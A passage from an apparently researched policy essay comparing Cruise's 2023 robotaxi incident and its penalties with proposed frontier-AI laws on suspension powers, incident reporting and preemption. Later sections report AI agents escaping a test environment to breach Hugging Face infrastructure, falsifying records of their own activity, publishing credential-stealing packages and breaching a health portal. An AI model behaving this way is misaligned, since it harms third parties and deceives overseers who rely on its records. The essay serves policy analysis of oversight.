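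Cruise was costing GM about $2 billion a year, so the three penalties together equaled roughly nine hours of spending. The settlement with the injured woman cost at least $8 million, nearly four times the penalties' total. Fines of this size could not have deterred GM. A company that expected to lose even one day of operation by being candid would have been better off financially staying silent and paying the fines.

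The suspension was a far more serious threat, but a threat this large can also backfire. An executive who believes that admitting a dangerous failure will shut the company down has a strong reason to keep quiet. To encourage disclosure, the DMV would have to treat companies that report failures promptly noticeably better than companies that hide them. Its new power to restrict operations makes this easier, because it could limit the cars of a company that comes forward and reserve full suspension for companies that hide failures, unless the danger itself requires taking every car off the road.

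Another weakness of the deferred prosecution agreement was that its safety compliance program soon had little to oversee. Cruise had to run the program and report on it every year for three years, but GM ended the robotaxi business within a month of the agreement.

Section 24 of the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a regulated company to give false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety, or to withhold information it has to provide. Managers can be liable as well as the company. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, which section 25 raises to 14 years in certain cases where someone dies or suffers serious injury.

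Under the British approach, prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, which avoids much of the argument over motives that arose with Cruise. The company can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Cruise would have struggled to show this, because it left its federal crash reports to a paralegal with little supervision. The approach is still untested, since the government does not plan to have the full scheme running until the second half of 2027.

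### Would harsher penalties make companies less candid?

The main argument against such laws is that people who fear prosecution stop talking. Lawyers take over the incident reports, engineers avoid putting their worries in writing, and regulators learn less about near misses that could warn of a disaster.

Aviation has an alternative. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other staff have been able to report near misses and safety concerns in confidence to a system run by NASA, without fear of retaliation. Aleksandar Bauranov argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AV companies need a similar system. They have no confidential, nonpunitive way to report near misses, which NHTSA's order does not cover.

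Bauranov also argues that the rest of the industry did not learn from Cruise's crash. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and scraped five parked vehicles as it tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it. He reports that NHTSA's database shows robotaxis continuing to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. San Francisco complained in 2023 that self-driving cars were interfering with emergency vehicles. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

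These examples do not prove that companies ignored the lesson, because Bauranov does not give a rate per mile. Robotaxis now drive much farther than they did in 2023, so some repeats are likely even if each car has become safer. His legal argument is stronger. Cruise's recall covered only its own 950 vehicles, and nothing obliged Waymo to check whether its cars might also drag someone. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration can describe an unsafe condition and order every affected operator to show that it has dealt with the problem. Bauranov wants Congress to give NHTSA the same power over AVs.

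Protected reporting and criminal penalties can coexist because they apply to different conduct. Aviation's system protects people who volunteer information about near misses, but it does not shield them from the consequences of accidents or crimes. AV regulators could likewise protect employees who report hazards early and penalize companies that file false reports after someone is hurt.

Cruise's conduct gives only modest support to the worry that harsh penalties discourage candor. In the messages that Quinn Emanuel quotes from the first night, executives worried mainly about headlines, and weaker penalties would not have changed that. A confidential channel to the DMV might have helped more, because over a hundred people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the DMV meeting and any one of them could have reported it.

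## How far do the lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Writers who compare these models with self-driving cars disagree about which lessons to draw from the cars.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA on safety, compared self-driving cars with other AI systems in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, before the October 2023 crash. She argues that both make statistical guesses and fail in ways that are hard to predict. Two of her examples are earlier Cruise crashes. In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and the other car hit it. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software treated the bus as an ordinary length and rejected lidar data that showed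 otherwise. Cummings wants regulators to set operating limits for AI systems and issue permits based on those limits, but she opposes a ban or a pause.

Cummings also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast has held up much less well than her point about unpredictable failures, because it understates the harm language models can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group.

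Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017 Congress failed to pass either of two bills to create a national framework for AVs. More than 278,000 people died in US traffic from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer argue that AVs would have saved many of them if they had arrived sooner. They fear that a patchwork of state laws will delay useful AI in the same way.

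Delaying a safer technology does lead to avoidable deaths. But the evidence that AVs are safer comes mostly from cars that companies ran years after 2017, so it cannot show that the 2017 cars were ready. Frazier and Thierer also want policymakers to rely on real-world results rather than speculative fears. This works for harms that happen often enough to measure. Regulators can compare Waymo's injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but no such rate exists for a catastrophe that has never happened.

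Neither article discusses the October 2023 suspension, so its relevance to frontier AI is a matter of inference from the laws and bills themselves.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, would let the government act first and hear objections later, as the DMV did with Cruise. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

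The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after a preliminary determination that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger were too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

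The Secretary could also restrict particular uses, customers or means of access, much as the DMV did with Waymo's freeway rides.

However, the threshold is far higher than the DMV's, which acted after one woman was hurt. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also take one of a few forms, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Injuries that a model caused one at a time would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many there were.

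The DMV suspended Cruise partly for misleading the government, but the Secretary could not suspend a model on that ground either. A high threshold makes sense for an order that could switch off a model nationwide, but leaving out this ground is harder to defend. Once a regulator learns that a company hid a dangerous failure, it has less reason to trust the rest of the company's safety evidence.

The bill would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they file an annual disclosure statement. This resembles a permit, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official would have to judge whether the model was safe.

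The bill's prospects are uncertain. In early September it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up that month and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November three other House members announced their own outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

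Two leading AI companies have proposed weaker powers.

| Rule or proposal | Who could stop the system | On what grounds | Must a court agree first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AV rules | DMV | Unreasonable risk or misrepresentation, among others | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
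| OpenAI's blueprint | The evaluator could not block a release | None | Not applicable |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating its draft AI safety bill in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal judge before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would decide "without deference" to the department and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

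In June, Anthropic had proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The October draft is a clear retreat from that proposal. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints but, by Hashim's account, did not commit Anthropic to dropping the court requirement.

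Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, because an official with the power to stop a model could use that power to punish a company for its politics. In March 2026 the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to allow Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. LawAI recounts that one federal judge found the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, though an appeals court upheld the exclusion.

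But requiring a court's approval first would leave the public exposed while the government gathered its evidence, a risk the DMV avoided with Cruise. A better safeguard would let Commerce act immediately and require a judge to review the order within days. The FRONTIER Act falls short here too, because it lets courts review a provisional order only on constitutional claims until a final order replaces it. A developer could go up to 45 days without a ruling from anyone outside the department.

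OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, would require a federal testing body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. CAISI could end up in the same position as NHTSA after the Cruise crash, which had the evidence while the system kept running.

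### What would a company have to report?

California already requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services, under a law known as SB 53. The term covers much less than it suggests. As LawAI explains, there are four categories:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if someone dies or is injured as a result
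- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Suppose a frontier model seriously injures one person, as Cruise's car did. The developer would have to report the injury only if it had lost control of the model or someone had interfered with the weights. The developer might argue that neither had happened, since even Cruise's car was carrying out a maneuver the company had designed.

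The Hugging Face breach would probably not be covered either. It caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The deception category might apply because some of the AI agents falsified records of their own activity, but only if OpenAI judged that their behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

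The federal bill and the European Union's AI Act would treat the two cases differently.

| Law or bill | One person seriously injured | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only after loss of control or interference with the weights | Probably not reportable |
| FRONTIER Act | Only after loss of control or interference with the weights | Probably reportable as loss of control |
| EU AI Act | Reportable if the model directly or indirectly caused it | Reportable on the European Commission's reading |

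The FRONTIER Act handles the breach better because it drops the requirement that a loss of control injure someone. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the bill does not define "loss of control," so the same kind of argument could arise.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to one person's health, so it comes closest to the rules for AVs. But it fits cyberattacks badly, because the relevant category is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission says that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

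OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach publicly and reported it to the EU's AI Office, which was a much better response than Cruise's. Its record on other incidents is worse. In May 2026 its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, according to LawAI. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it told the AI Office. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

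It is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report either incident, and that uncertainty is a problem. LawAI recommends that California list events a developer can observe, such as a model circumventing its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, and require developers to report them whether or not anyone is hurt. NHTSA's approach is similar, in that a crash with a pedestrian must be reported without anyone having to decide what it shows about the car's design.

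California may adopt something similar. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments to SB 53, including a new definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

SB 53 requires very little detail in incident reports, so widening the definition of a reportable incident would not be enough. A developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal use, and add a "short and plain" description. Cruise could have met a similar standard without mentioning that its car had dragged the pedestrian. SB 53 also does not require developers to update their reports, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot use the law to demand a technical investigation.

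The FRONTIER Act has a related gap. It prohibits developers from knowingly giving a false impression in the public reports that accompany new models, but not in incident reports, the type of report in which Cruise made its criminal false statement. Prosecutors could still use the general federal law on false records that they used against Cruise, but they would have to prove intent.

The bill improves on the Cruise case in other ways. A developer that broke the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The maximum for a single violation lasting 15 days would be $15 million, whereas the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 for 15 days. The bill would also let any member of the public, including a developer's employees, report an incident confidentially, but officials would only be required to review reports from developers.

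### State or federal authority?

The case for federal control is stronger for frontier AI than for AVs, because a developer usually offers the same model in every state at once, while a car in San Francisco doesn't endanger people in Ohio. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road."

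The bill would preempt state rules on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate businesses that use AI.

States could not require permits like the DMV's to address catastrophic risks, because the bill's section on audits also covers any approval a state requires before a model is released. It does not expressly stop a state court from suspending a model. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also prevent such suspensions.

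Under the bill, states would get information more freely than they do from NHTSA. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

Khan, discussing OpenAI's blueprint, warns that Congress could displace state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. Until then, developers might have no working duty to report to anyone in the United States. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal system is running.

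Federal rules may also be harder to correct. After the Cruise suspension, the DMV wrote rules giving itself new powers without waiting for a new state law. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce write some rules, but the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. Lowering it may be the change Commerce most needs to make, because LawAI expects more efficient methods to produce models below the threshold that are more capable than today's best. Only Congress could extend the law to those models.

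### Where the comparison breaks down

Honest disclosure matters even more for frontier AI than it did for Cruise, because outsiders have fewer ways to check a developer's account. Cruise's crash happened on a public street, and the car's cameras recorded it. Harm from a frontier model may be spread across many computers, and the victims may not know that AI was responsible.

An AI developer's evidence may also be less reliable than Cruise's. Cruise's recordings were accurate, even though its account of them was incomplete. In the Hugging Face breach, some of the agents had falsified their own records, so a regulator could demand every file that day and still be misled. LawAI therefore wants California to be able to compel testimony and examine the systems themselves with outside experts, and to require developers to preserve evidence for five years.

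Stopping a model can be easier than stopping a fleet if the model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access without collecting vehicles. It is much harder if the developer has published the weights, because anyone may have a copy. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, but it could not retrieve copies held by other people around the world. For these models, a power to suspend after release is close to useless, and any effective check has to come before the weights are public.

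Many of the proposals focus on release, but a model can do harm before it is released. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release evaluation might never have covered it. LawAI thinks this model alone could not have triggered the EU's reporting duty. The breach fell more clearly under the EU's rules because it also involved a second model, which OpenAI released to the public that month.

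California's AV rules avoid this mistake by requiring permits for testing too. The equivalent for AI would be to regulate risky internal testing and use. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this, since its emergency orders could cover development and internal use. Large developers would also normally have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

Permits themselves are harder to copy. The DMV can require 50,000 miles of testing because those miles expose a car to many of the situations it will later face. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a frontier AI model. A model might also pass every test and become dangerous later, when someone gives it new tools or finds a way around its safeguards. An official who approved a model on today's tests would be relying heavily on the developer's judgment, as the DMV once did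 with Cruise.
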